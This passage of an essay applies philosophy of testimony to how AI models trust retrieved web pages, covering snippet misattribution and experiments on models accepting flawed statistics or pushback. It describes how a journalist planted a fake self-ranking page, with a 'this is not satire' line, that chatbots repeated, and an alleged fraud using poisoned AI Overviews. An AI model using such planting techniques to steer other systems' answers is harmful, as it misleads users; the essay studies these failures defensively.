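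Research by Morgan Wack and others, which Abu-Fadel also describes, supports the same conclusion. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had addressed. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, so their work may not account for all of the difference.

The NPR test shows that for questions like these, a model that used only the first page of results would sometimes find nothing there to correct a false claim. Agreement among the results would not help much, especially if several had copied one source. The test can't show how often a snippet misrepresents the page it comes from, because its figures are for whole pages of results.

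In the same test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had published no such thing. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. So a machine-written answer can name the wrong source for a claim, which is a different error from a snippet leaving the source out.

### Citing a snippet and citing a page

Suppose a user asks whether machines can testify, and a model finds Freiman and Miller's chapter through a snippet that quotes four words from its abstract, "only humans can testify". The model might answer that, according to Freiman and Miller, only humans can testify, and cite the chapter's address.

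The full sentence in the chapter calls this "a standard view in epistemology", and the next sentence begins with "However". The chapter goes on to argue that devices can testify under some conditions, though not in the way humans do. If the model had relied on the search result without opening the chapter, it would have cited the chapter for a view the chapter argues against, with a real quotation and a working link.

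That snippet is invented, but real search software also cuts this abstract short. One search excerpt from a catalogue entry for *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018) keeps the "However" and breaks off at "cannot easily swit", in the second of four differences between humans and machines. The half-word shows that text is missing, but an extract that ended at a full stop might look complete. The entry also dates the chapter to 2018, while the authors' manuscript gives 2020, so the details given with an extract may need checking too.

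A snippet is evidence that a page contains certain words. To say what the author claims, a model should normally open the page and read enough of the surrounding text to see whether the author is asserting, reporting or denying the statement. It then has to decide whether the author is credible.

When the page won't open, or the stakes are too low to justify reading it, the model can still use the snippet, but it should say that it saw only a search extract and should not present the extract as the author's view. A link alone doesn't make this clear, because the address is the same whether the model read the whole chapter or four words of it. A user who sees the link will probably assume that the model read the chapter.

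## The invented hot-dog champion and trust in a single page

A model that reads a whole page still has to decide whether to believe the author. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested what happens when the author is lying and nobody else has written about the subject. Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, had told him that people were changing chatbots' answers by publishing articles on their own websites.

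### A contest in South Dakota

In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview about the test, Germain says he posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists, cited a recent South Dakota contest that never took place, and ranked himself first. The rest of the list included real reporters, who had given permission, and invented ones. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

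Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that the systems cited Germain's post as a source, although no independent report supported it. Claude treated the article as a possible joke and didn't pass on its details. The other chatbots sometimes flagged the same possibility. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* reports that Germain then added "this is not satire" to his post, and the chatbots accepted it as true.

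Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. His interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it while they were recording, and Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

In another attempt, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though he wrote in the BBC article that it was false. If he is right, his correction helped keep the false claim in the chatbot's answer. But he is only guessing about a single attempt, and he couldn't remember whether it involved Google or ChatGPT.

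Google and OpenAI admitted that their tools can make mistakes, and Google said its filters keep 99% of search results free of spam. That average is weak evidence about the results for a question almost nobody asks. In May 2026, Google expanded its definition of search spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Google said it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Search, so the timing doesn't show that Germain's test prompted it.

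The policy may keep some planted pages away from models, but a model still has to judge any that get through. Philosophers of testimony disagree about where that judgment should start.

### Hume's witnesses

**Reductionism** holds that trusting a source requires other evidence that the source is reliable. David Hume gave the classic argument for it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He saw no necessary connection between what people say and what is true. He argued that people trust witnesses because they have found that witnesses' reports usually match the facts, just as they expect heat from a fire because they have felt it before. They should therefore trust each kind of report as far as experience has shown it to be accurate.

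Hume also says people should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or testify hesitantly or too violently. Germain's article had only one witness, Germain himself, and he had an interest in the claim because it gave him a title. The sentence "this is not satire" is a fairly good example of asserting something too violently, since people who report real contests rarely need to add it.

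A model following Hume would look for a record of accuracy, but the record would need to cover the kind of claim being made. Google says it generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of other pages on the same domain. This is a sensible use of past experience and would probably work well for Germain's articles about technology, but it would work badly for a ranking in which he came first.

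### Reid's children

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, defended an early version of **anti-reductionism**, or belief by default, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought that people have a natural tendency to say what they believe, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity.

Reid argued that people don't learn to trust from experience. If they did, small children would trust others least, because they have the least experience. But small children trust almost everyone, and become more careful after people deceive them. Reid also thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth.

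On this view, a model may start by believing Germain but should stop when it finds signs of deceit. His self-awarded title is one such sign, because it gives him a motive to deceive.

Reid's argument is harder to apply to search results in general. A child hears a fairly ordinary sample of what people around it say. A search engine picks the page that best matches a query, and people with something to gain write pages to match. Even if every author on the web told the truth a hundred times for each lie, the model could still retrieve the lie.

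Germain mentions a study of what ChatGPT cites when people ask for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Some of these companies may well have the best product, but they would have written much the same post even if they didn't.

### Coady's circle inside a model

In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could collect the evidence Hume requires for trusting testimony. Hume appeals to "our" experience of how often reports match the facts. If he means each person's own experience, there is far too little of it. Most people have never checked a map of a distant country against the coastline, or an encyclopedia's dates against the archives. If he means everyone's combined experience, each person knows nearly all of it from other people's reports, so the evidence would itself be mostly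 testimony.

This problem is at least as serious for a language model. If a model doubts Germain's article because people who rank themselves are often biased or joking, it learned that from other writers, and its reasons for trusting those writers will come from still others.

A model can discover some kinds of unreliability without trusting any source. Suppose ten accounting software companies each publish a ranking that puts their own product first. At most one of the ten can be right. A model trained on many such rankings could learn to discount them from their conflicts alone.

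Grounds for trust are harder to find in this way, because ten companies that agree may all be wrong. Coady's circle is therefore a bigger problem for justifying trust in a source than for justifying doubt. In the hot-dog case, the model needed a reason for doubt, and it could have found one without circular reasoning.

Models can also get some evidence that doesn't depend on testimony. If a model follows a programming guide and the code runs, it has tested the guide instead of taking the author's word. Enough tests like this might show that a site's programming guides are reliable, but they would show little about its news reports and even less about what it says about eating contests.

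Coady concluded that reductionism sets too strict a standard, since people clearly know a great deal from testimony. A critic could object that this argument doesn't apply to language models, because it isn't obvious that they know anything. But the reductionist standard would keep a model from relying on an encyclopedia for Claude Shannon's birth date, and few people would want a model to be that cautious.

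### Fricker's two checks

In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker still requires evidence, but much less of it. A hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is trustworthy about this subject on this occasion, not that testimony in general is reliable. An adult can use things learned from other people to judge that. This avoids most of Coady's circle, because a model's evidence about Germain's article doesn't depend on Germain.

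For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent. The hearer monitors the speaker for signs that either quality is missing, often without deliberate thought, as when someone notices that a salesman is avoiding a question. The hearer has to be actively sensitive to such signs, rather than believing by default until problems become obvious.

Germain knew whether he had won an eating contest, but his claim was insincere. A model that judges sources by their expertise could easily miss this, because a respected technology journalist with a site in his own name looks like a good source on technology journalists.

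The model can't see the author's face or hear his voice, but it can notice that the subject is ridiculous and that he ranks himself first. It could also search for one of the other competitors and find no journalist by that name. Experiments on how closely models check sources give a better idea of how often they make such checks.

A model checking whether Germain was sincere shouldn't have relied on his sentence "this is not satire," because if he might not mean what he writes, he might not mean that sentence either. It needed evidence that didn't come from him.

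### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) defends a more general default. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

Burge argues that if a message is intelligible, that is a sign it came from a rational source. Reason aims at truth, he says, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a guide to the truth. The hearer can therefore accept the message without first checking the speaker's record. Burge calls this warrant an entitlement because the hearer has it even if they have never thought of the argument. He knows that rational people lie when it suits them, but he treats this as an exception that the hearer doesn't need to rule out before accepting the message.

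Germain's article was easy to understand, and he presented it as true, so a model would at first be entitled to believe him. It would lose that entitlement because the reasons against believing him were stronger. Burge's principle therefore does not support the chatbots that repeated the ranking.

The principle may also be weaker on the web than in conversation. A spammer can use a language model to produce thousands of clear, grammatical pages without caring which of them are true. If much of what a search engine finds was written this way, an intelligible page is weaker evidence that anyone was trying to get the facts right. Burge could reply that this is just another reason for doubt, which his principle already allows for. But then a model would need to consider that reason on most product searches, and the default would seldom settle whether to believe a page.

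### What Lackey asks of both sides

Jennifer Lackey thinks reductionists and anti-reductionists each leave out half of what is needed. Reductionists concentrate on the hearer's reasons, but a hearer can have excellent reasons to trust an unreliable speaker. Anti-reductionists ask too little of the hearer, which she illustrates with her story of the aliens' notebook.

In *Learning from Words* (2008), she requires that the speaker's statement be reliable, and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it and no undefeated defeaters. The hearer must also be able to tell good testimony from bad, in surroundings where reliable testimony is available. The positive reasons only have to make it rational to accept what the speaker says. They don't need to justify the belief on their own, since the speaker's reliability supplies much of the justification.

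Germain's statement was unreliable, so on Lackey's account nobody could get a warranted belief from it, however careful they were. The chatbots also failed as hearers, because they ignored or dismissed the reasons for doubt.

These failures can occur separately. IBTimes UK's *Google Search Result Falsely Declares Sam Altman Dead* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google Search briefly showed a false death notice for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, after someone vandalised his Wikipedia page. Wikipedia's record is a fairly good reason to believe what it says about a famous person's life. The fault lay first with the vandal, although a careful reader would have wondered why no newspaper had reported the death.

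Lackey's distinction is useful to developers because the two failures call for different remedies, and a company that adopts only one will still have problems. Google's spam policy is meant to improve the pages that reach a model, which helps on the speaker's side. Training a model to notice when an author is praising himself helps on the hearer's side.

### Why a page with no rivals is weak evidence

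Nobody had contradicted Germain's article, but this doesn't count in its favour, because nobody publishes a denial of a contest they have never heard of. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, which makes it easy for a single page to dominate.

How much a page should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the page is to exist if its claim is true than if it is false. This comparison is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives a simple way to use it:

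odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.10 that a certain journalist won an eating contest, which means odds of 1 to 9. It then finds a page of official results from the contest's organisers that names him as the winner. There is a 60% chance that such a page would exist if he had won, and a 3% chance if he hadn't, because organisers rarely invent winners. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20, so the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 0.69.

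Now suppose the model finds only a page by the journalist himself. The chance that he would write it if he had won is again 60%. But he would enjoy the attention either way, so the chance that he would write it if he hadn't won is 40%. The ratio of these chances is only 1.5, so the odds that he won rise to 1.5 to 9, and the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.14.

Hume had a similar rule for miracles. He said testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In the invented example, the chance that the journalist won and wrote his page is 0.06, and the chance that he didn't win and wrote it anyway is 0.36. The second is six times as great, so the model should think the page is much more likely to be false than true.

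The lack of other reports can be evidence too. If the contest had taken place, a local newspaper or another competitor would probably have mentioned it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody else would write about a real contest, and it is almost certain that nobody else would write about an imaginary one. The model should then multiply the odds by a further 0.2, which brings the probability down to about 0.03, lower than before the model found the page.

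A model still shouldn't reject every claim with only one source, because a single page can be strong evidence when false pages of that kind are rare. If a village bakery's website says that it closes at four, the lack of other sources doesn't count against it, since nobody else is likely to have published the hours. The baker also has a good reason to get the time right, because customers who arrive after closing will be annoyed.

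Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), where they all rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed its own monastery. Other people had contradicted this false story by reporting that Russia shelled the building.

### How readily models accept a document

Germain's test involved a few chatbots and a few silly questions. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models more systematically, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. They recorded each model's own answer, then asked again after adding assertions, some right and some wrong, from a user, a document or both. They used the same templates to word user and document assertions, so that differences in the models' answers would come mostly from which source an assertion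 was attributed to.

When a model's own answer was wrong and the source's was right, the model switched to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the set of questions. When the model was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the helpful corrections but resists fewer than half of the harmful ones. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, again depending on the source and the questions.

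For example, one version of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 66% of the questions correctly on its own. It got 97% right when the added assertions were correct and 11% when they were wrong.

Models gave more weight to documents than to users in 39 of 54 combinations of a model and a question set. The training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant strengthened this preference. In Meta's Llama models, the average ratio of users' influence to documents' influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. But when GPT-4o rewrote the assertions to suit each question, the ratio was close to 1 across the 27 models. The source seems to have mattered less when the claim sounded natural, which is the opposite of what should happen under the testimony view.

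The experiment shows how easily these models gave way to a bare assertion, but it didn't test how well a current model would judge a real website. The documents had no author, date or web address, so the models had almost nothing to judge them by except their own knowledge of the answer. Most of the models also had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. All 27 models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, and GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge much more than the others did.

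On the other hand, the models in the experiment often had a correct answer of their own, but a model asked about hot-dog champions has none, so it has one less reason to reject the page's claim.

Li and colleagues then trained two small models on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting assertions. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a wrong source 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted a helpful correction 65% of the time, down from 92%. Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about much the same trade-off, in which a hearer who is harder to fool also disbelieves more people who are telling the truth.

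Tests on more recent chatbots are less precise but closer to ordinary use. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. After publication, a chatbot could have found a defeater, but an error doesn't show whether it ignored the article or never found it. Some questions were about images, which a chatbot can misjudge without relying on anyone's word.

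Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer test, in which the organisation asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established false claims.

Some of their mistakes came from trusting old information. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the government had replaced it with £9.95 in June 2025. The old figure may have come from a reliable publisher, but it should not have been used because it was out of date.

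Other mistakes had nothing to do with trust. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August itself.

### Whether default trust failed

The hot-dog case is a weak argument against believing testimony by default. The default applies only when there is no good reason for doubt, and here there were several, most of them in the article. Some of the chatbots even said the article might be a joke, but they made the mistake of dropping that doubt because Germain denied it. Claude's answer suggests that the article contained enough to make a reader suspicious, although a test this small can't show why Claude responded differently.

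A harder case would have no warning signs. Suppose a prankster makes a plain website for a village bowls club and falsely writes that the members elected a Mrs Hart as treasurer in March. Nobody seems to gain from the claim, and nobody would expect other sources to report it. An anti-reductionist would let the model believe it. A reductionist probably would too, because bowls clubs are usually right about who their treasurer is. The belief would be false, but neither of them would have been unreasonable to allow it.

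Default trust is harder to defend on subjects where planted pages are common. A model that has learned how often companies rank themselves first has a reason to doubt every such ranking, including the honest ones. It would then need positive evidence, such as an independent test of the products, before recommending anything. An anti-reductionist can accept this by saying that the default has been defeated, but would then be giving the model the same advice as Fricker or Hume.

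The consequences can be much worse than a false eating record. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used false claims in Google's summaries to convince women that he played in the NFL. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. A model asked whether a man played in the NFL shouldn't rely on a page he could have written himself. Teams publish lists of their players, and if his name is on none of them, that is strong evidence that he didn't play.

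No such list exists for hot-dog eating among journalists, but a model could still have told the user that Germain ranks himself first on his own website and that no other source mentions the contest. Germain points out that people who find his article through an ordinary search can see whose website it is and may suspect he is biased. An answer that named him as the source would have given the chatbots' users the same chance to suspect bias.

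## An impossible statistic and how closely models check sources

Readers could doubt Germain because he had ranked himself first. They can doubt some other claims without knowing anything about the author. Suppose an analyst writes that a software company keeps 75% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample, and it narrows as the sample grows. With 2,400 accounts, it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take about eight million accounts, so the reported figures can't all be right.

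A model can work this out from the message alone. How often models do so depends on their vigilance.

### Why communication needs vigilance

**Epistemic vigilance** means checking who makes a claim and whether the claim is coherent. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for this because speakers and hearers want different things. Hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on hearers and may achieve it more easily with a falsehood. If hearers believed everything, speakers could mislead them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile.

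Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a good deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when someone behaves oddly. Sperber and colleagues use this point against the default trust that Reid and Burge defended, because a hearer who wasn't already checking would have trouble finding a reason for doubt.

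Checking the source means asking whether the speaker knows the facts and wants to share them. The answer can change with the subject and the occasion. In one of their examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but she is less reliable when she is selling a print.

Checking the content means comparing the claim with what the hearer already believes. Sperber and colleagues think this takes fairly little effort, because understanding a claim brings related beliefs to mind. Suppose the hearer believes Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so the hearer has to doubt either Lucy or the belief that Gil is a doctor.

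The figures in the analyst's own message conflict with each other. The analyst may have mistyped the interval or invented it, and in either case the interval gives the reader no reason to trust the 75% more.

### Watching for lies and catching them

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that people look out for deception but doubts that they often catch it. Research on lie detection has found that liars give only a few weak signs. Michaelian concludes that testimony is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. He thinks that careful, deliberate checking works well but takes effort, and that people seldom do it.

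Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. For example, if customers count their change, cashiers have a reason not to cheat, so customers will seldom catch them cheating. A low rate of detected lies therefore doesn't show that vigilance is unimportant. But the reply works only if speakers expect some checks to succeed.

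Likewise, if people who write pages for models to find learn that invented statistics make models believe their pages, they have a reason to invent more.

Michaelian's distinction between looking out for deception and catching it is useful for models too, although their problem may be the reverse of the one he describes. They can often catch a flaw when told to look for it, but they may not look otherwise.

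### Four sources in a work thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with six models. In one of their invented scenarios, colleagues at an investment firm discuss what share of its customers a company retains. A senior partner gives an impression, other messages pass on figures from a bank and another company, and the firm's own analyst reports a result. Someone then asks the model for its best estimate. The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

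The analyst's message came in six versions. One gave only a number. Three added a sensible description of the method, either alone, with sound statistics, or with statistics that Pradhan and Goley considered impossible. The last two described a method that didn't suit the task, one with statistics and one without. Pradhan and Goley also varied which side each source took, whether the thread revealed conflicts of interest, and how senior the partner seemed. This gave 2,304 versions of each scenario. They ran each version 20 times per model, for a total of over a million trials.

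They measured how far a model followed the analyst, whom they call the focal source, with an index:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. A model scores 0 if its estimate matches the consensus and 1 if its estimate matches the analyst's figure.

In one trial, the other sources put retention at 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. The analyst put it at 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it would estimate "around 52-55%". The midpoint, 53.5%, gives an index of (53.5 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or about 0.87. The model had moved most of the way to the analyst's figure, although it had already noted that the interval was suspiciously narrow.

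### The same claim on its own

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message by itself, told it to act as a statistical reviewer, and asked it to point out any problems. Because all six models criticised every message, including the sound ones, Pradhan and Goley counted a flaw as caught only if the model identified the specific problem.

| Model | Retention: interval too narrow | Advertising: p-value too small | Disease: correlation too high |
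|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

The advertising flaw is much harder to see. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the advertising had no effect. The analyst compared 14 regions, seven of which received the advertising. There are 3,432 ways to choose those seven, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the alternatives can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003. But other kinds of test can give smaller values, and the message doesn't specify that the analyst used this kind, so missing the flaw is partly excusable.

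In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley say that measurement error should keep this correlation below about 0.75, but also that the highest published value is about 0.87, which is above that limit. The analyst's figure is therefore very implausible, but perhaps not impossible. Only the retention interval is clearly impossible from the message alone.

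### What the statistics did in the thread

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible description of the method moved the models' estimates most of the way to the analyst's figure. Sound statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of this extra effect, averaged across the models and scenarios. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more weight than no statistics at all.

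Descriptions of unsuitable methods had little effect, so the models weren't responding to technical language alone. The sensible descriptions also gave more detail about the data, which may explain part of the difference.

To check whether a precise number had simply pulled the estimates towards it, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source without giving an estimate. The models named the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave a bare number.

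The 74% average hides a large difference between scenarios. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the influence that all four sources had on the estimate. For retention, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a 60% share with the method alone, 72% with sound statistics, and 60% with the impossible interval. The corresponding figures were 44%, 66% and 44% for Sonnet 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4. These three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit, which is how Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader would treat it. The other three models gave it some credit. (These shares include threads in which other sources sided with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%.)

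In the other two scenarios, all six models gave the analyst at least as large a share when the statistics were flawed as when they were sound. That isn't surprising for advertising, because the models rarely caught the flaw even when looking for it. The disease scenario is better evidence that models leave an ability unused. Five of the six caught the implausible correlation at least 75% of the time when the message stood alone, but in the thread they gave it at least as much credit as a sound one.

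The sources' interests had little effect on the models either. Some threads revealed a conflict of interest, for example that the analyst had built the model while proposing the company as an investment. These disclosures moved the index by only 0.018 on average, while adding a method and sound statistics to a bare claim moved it by 0.445. Some of the hints were easy to miss, though. One was only "They came in on the B", meaning that the company quoted had invested in an earlier funding round.

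### Noticing a flaw and trusting the source anyway

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) distinguishes two parts of vigilance in people who use AI, an automatic check and the disposition to act on its results. A student may notice that an answer contradicts the textbook and still accept it because it sounds confident. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment failed both to detect problems and to act on those they detected.

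Pradhan and Goley used another model to classify the written reasoning of five of the six models. GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available. In the retention scenario, the five models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the flawed statistic in at most about 6% of trials.

Models often endorsed the analyst even when they questioned the retention interval. Opus did so in 65% of these cases and Sonnet in 48%. In one trial, OLMo suspected "p-hacking" (searching the data until something looks significant) and then adopted the analyst's 75% exactly. Qwen wrote that the interval seemed almost too precise, but went on "assuming it's correct".

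These percentages are rough, because a human checker agreed only moderately with the classifier about when a model's reasoning included doubts about a statistic. Written reasoning can also leave out things that affect the answer. Opus gave the impossible interval no extra weight on average, but its reasoning included doubts about the interval in only 15% of trials, so the flaw may have reduced the interval's influence on its answers more often than the reasoning shows.

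Endorsing a source after questioning one of its figures can be reasonable. In the retention thread, the analyst described the data, while the alternatives were a partner's impression and two second-hand numbers. A reader could decide the interval was a slip and still reasonably prefer the analyst's 75%. Opus's reasoning in one disease trial is harder to defend. It said the 0.97 correlation might reflect overfitting (a method fitting the quirks of its data), then cited the same correlation as a reason to rely on the analyst.

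### Better checking and more suspicion

Pradhan and Goley tried to get the models to use their ability by adding instructions. Telling them to think critically about all the sources had almost no effect. A more specific checklist told them to check, for instance, whether an interval's width fits the sample size, and to give less weight to any source that failed.

Under the checklist, Opus's index for impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its index for sound statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Sonnet's index fell from 0.64 to 0.19 for impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.42 for sound ones. For Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased trust in both kinds of statistics.

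In the strongest models (Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4), the gap between the two indexes grew from 0.10 or less to more than 0.20. These models became more suspicious of everything, but they also became better at telling sound statistics from impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as "blanket skepticism", which is only partly right for these models.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure these two changes separately. They had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models. Sometimes the model was right and the user pushed it towards a wrong answer, and sometimes the reverse. They used a standard measure of discrimination called d′:

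d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F is the proportion in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one model gives way to 80% of right users and 30% of wrong ones, and another gives way to 50% and 9%. Their d′ scores are about 1.4 and 1.3. The second model gives way much less often, but it is no better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

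Some of the simulated users cited a textbook without saying what was in it. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and the models couldn't open it. Compared with plain disagreement, these citations made five of the seven models more likely to give way and made four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Much like the analyst's interval, the citations looked like evidence, and the models gave them weight without checking them. Stronger wording made little difference for most models.

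Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. With this instruction, when users claimed authority, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave in to 11% of the users who were wrong, down from 97%, but also to only 38% of those who were right, down from 99%. Llama was the only model that got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain may have come from starting so close to 100% on both measures.

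This experiment tested responses to users, not retrieved pages, and the questions the users got right may have differed in difficulty from those they got wrong. It still supports the same caution about instructions. A developer who sees a model reject more bad claims should also check how many good ones it now rejects.

In a second experiment, the models acted as customer service agents and were instructed to change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without confirmation, including some that had easily given up correct answers. These models used a check when their instructions required it before they acted and they could see the result.

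### What the models represent

Pradhan and Goley also used probes on two of the models, Qwen and OLMo. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, with scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the thread, the probes could distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, with average scores of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, but could barely distinguish sound statistics from impossible ones, with scores of 0.52 and 0.56.

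When the message stood alone, the scores for sound and impossible statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. But Pradhan and Goley counted a probe that was consistently wrong as a success, because its errors show that the model represents the difference in some form. So the two models may have no general signal for "impossible" even when reviewing a single claim.

The models had not simply lost the information in the thread, either. When Pradhan and Goley trained and tested a probe on the retention thread alone, it identified the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly. The probe may only have recognised the unusual digits, but the model still had information it could have used.

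To find out what affected the estimate, Pradhan and Goley scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's description and then restored it one layer at a time. In Qwen, this restored the original estimate in nearly the same way whether the statistics were sound or impossible. The description mattered most when the analyst stood alone, and very little when most of the other sources agreed. They ran this test with the model's reasoning switched off, so it may miss corrections that the model would make while reasoning. However, the overall pattern was similar in the four models they tested both with and without reasoning.

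The experiment's main comparison changed both the number of sources and the instructions. Models that saw the claim alone were told to look for statistical problems, while models that saw the thread were asked for an estimate. The models may therefore have missed flaws in the thread because they weren't asked to look for them, rather than because there were more sources. Showing a model the analyst's message alone and asking only for an estimate would help separate these explanations. The percentages also may not carry over to a current model reading web pages, because all the threads had the same four kinds of source and the models are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

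### An ability that goes unused

Fricker requires a hearer to be actively sensitive to signs that a speaker is insincere or mistaken. A model that can find such signs but doesn't look for them fails this condition. Most of the models failed it in this way with the disease statistics. Opus did better with the retention interval, because it gave the analyst less weight when the interval was impossible than when it was sound.

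On Fricker's view, the failure also affects what models believe when the statistics are sound. If a model would have trusted the analyst just as much had they reported an implausible correlation, its trust in a sound correlation isn't the result of monitoring. An anti-reductionist could still say that the model is entitled to believe the sound report, since there is no reason to doubt it.

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) objects that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. But its evidence comes from research on how well people detect deception, whereas comparing an interval with a sample size is arithmetic, which models can clearly do. It is less clear how often they would raise false alarms, since as reviewers they also criticised every sound message.

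Lackey requires a hearer to be able to tell good testimony from bad. Most of the models fail this condition too, at least for the disease statistics, if the ability has to work where the hearer receives the testimony. The condition looks easier to meet because the models have the ability when someone asks them to review a claim. But an ability that works only during a review gives little protection in a thread, so the stricter reading is more useful.

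Even on a more generous reading, Lackey also requires that the hearer have no undefeated defeaters. A model that calls an interval suspicious has a defeater, and it can't remove the defeater by assuming that the interval is correct. A model that never notices the problem is a less clear case, because it has no doubt to ignore. But the message contained everything it needed to find the problem, and it was able to do the calculation. If overlooking the flaw protected its warrant, a careless reader could be warranted in believing the interval when a careful reader would not be.

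## Health authorities that disagree and the choice among experts

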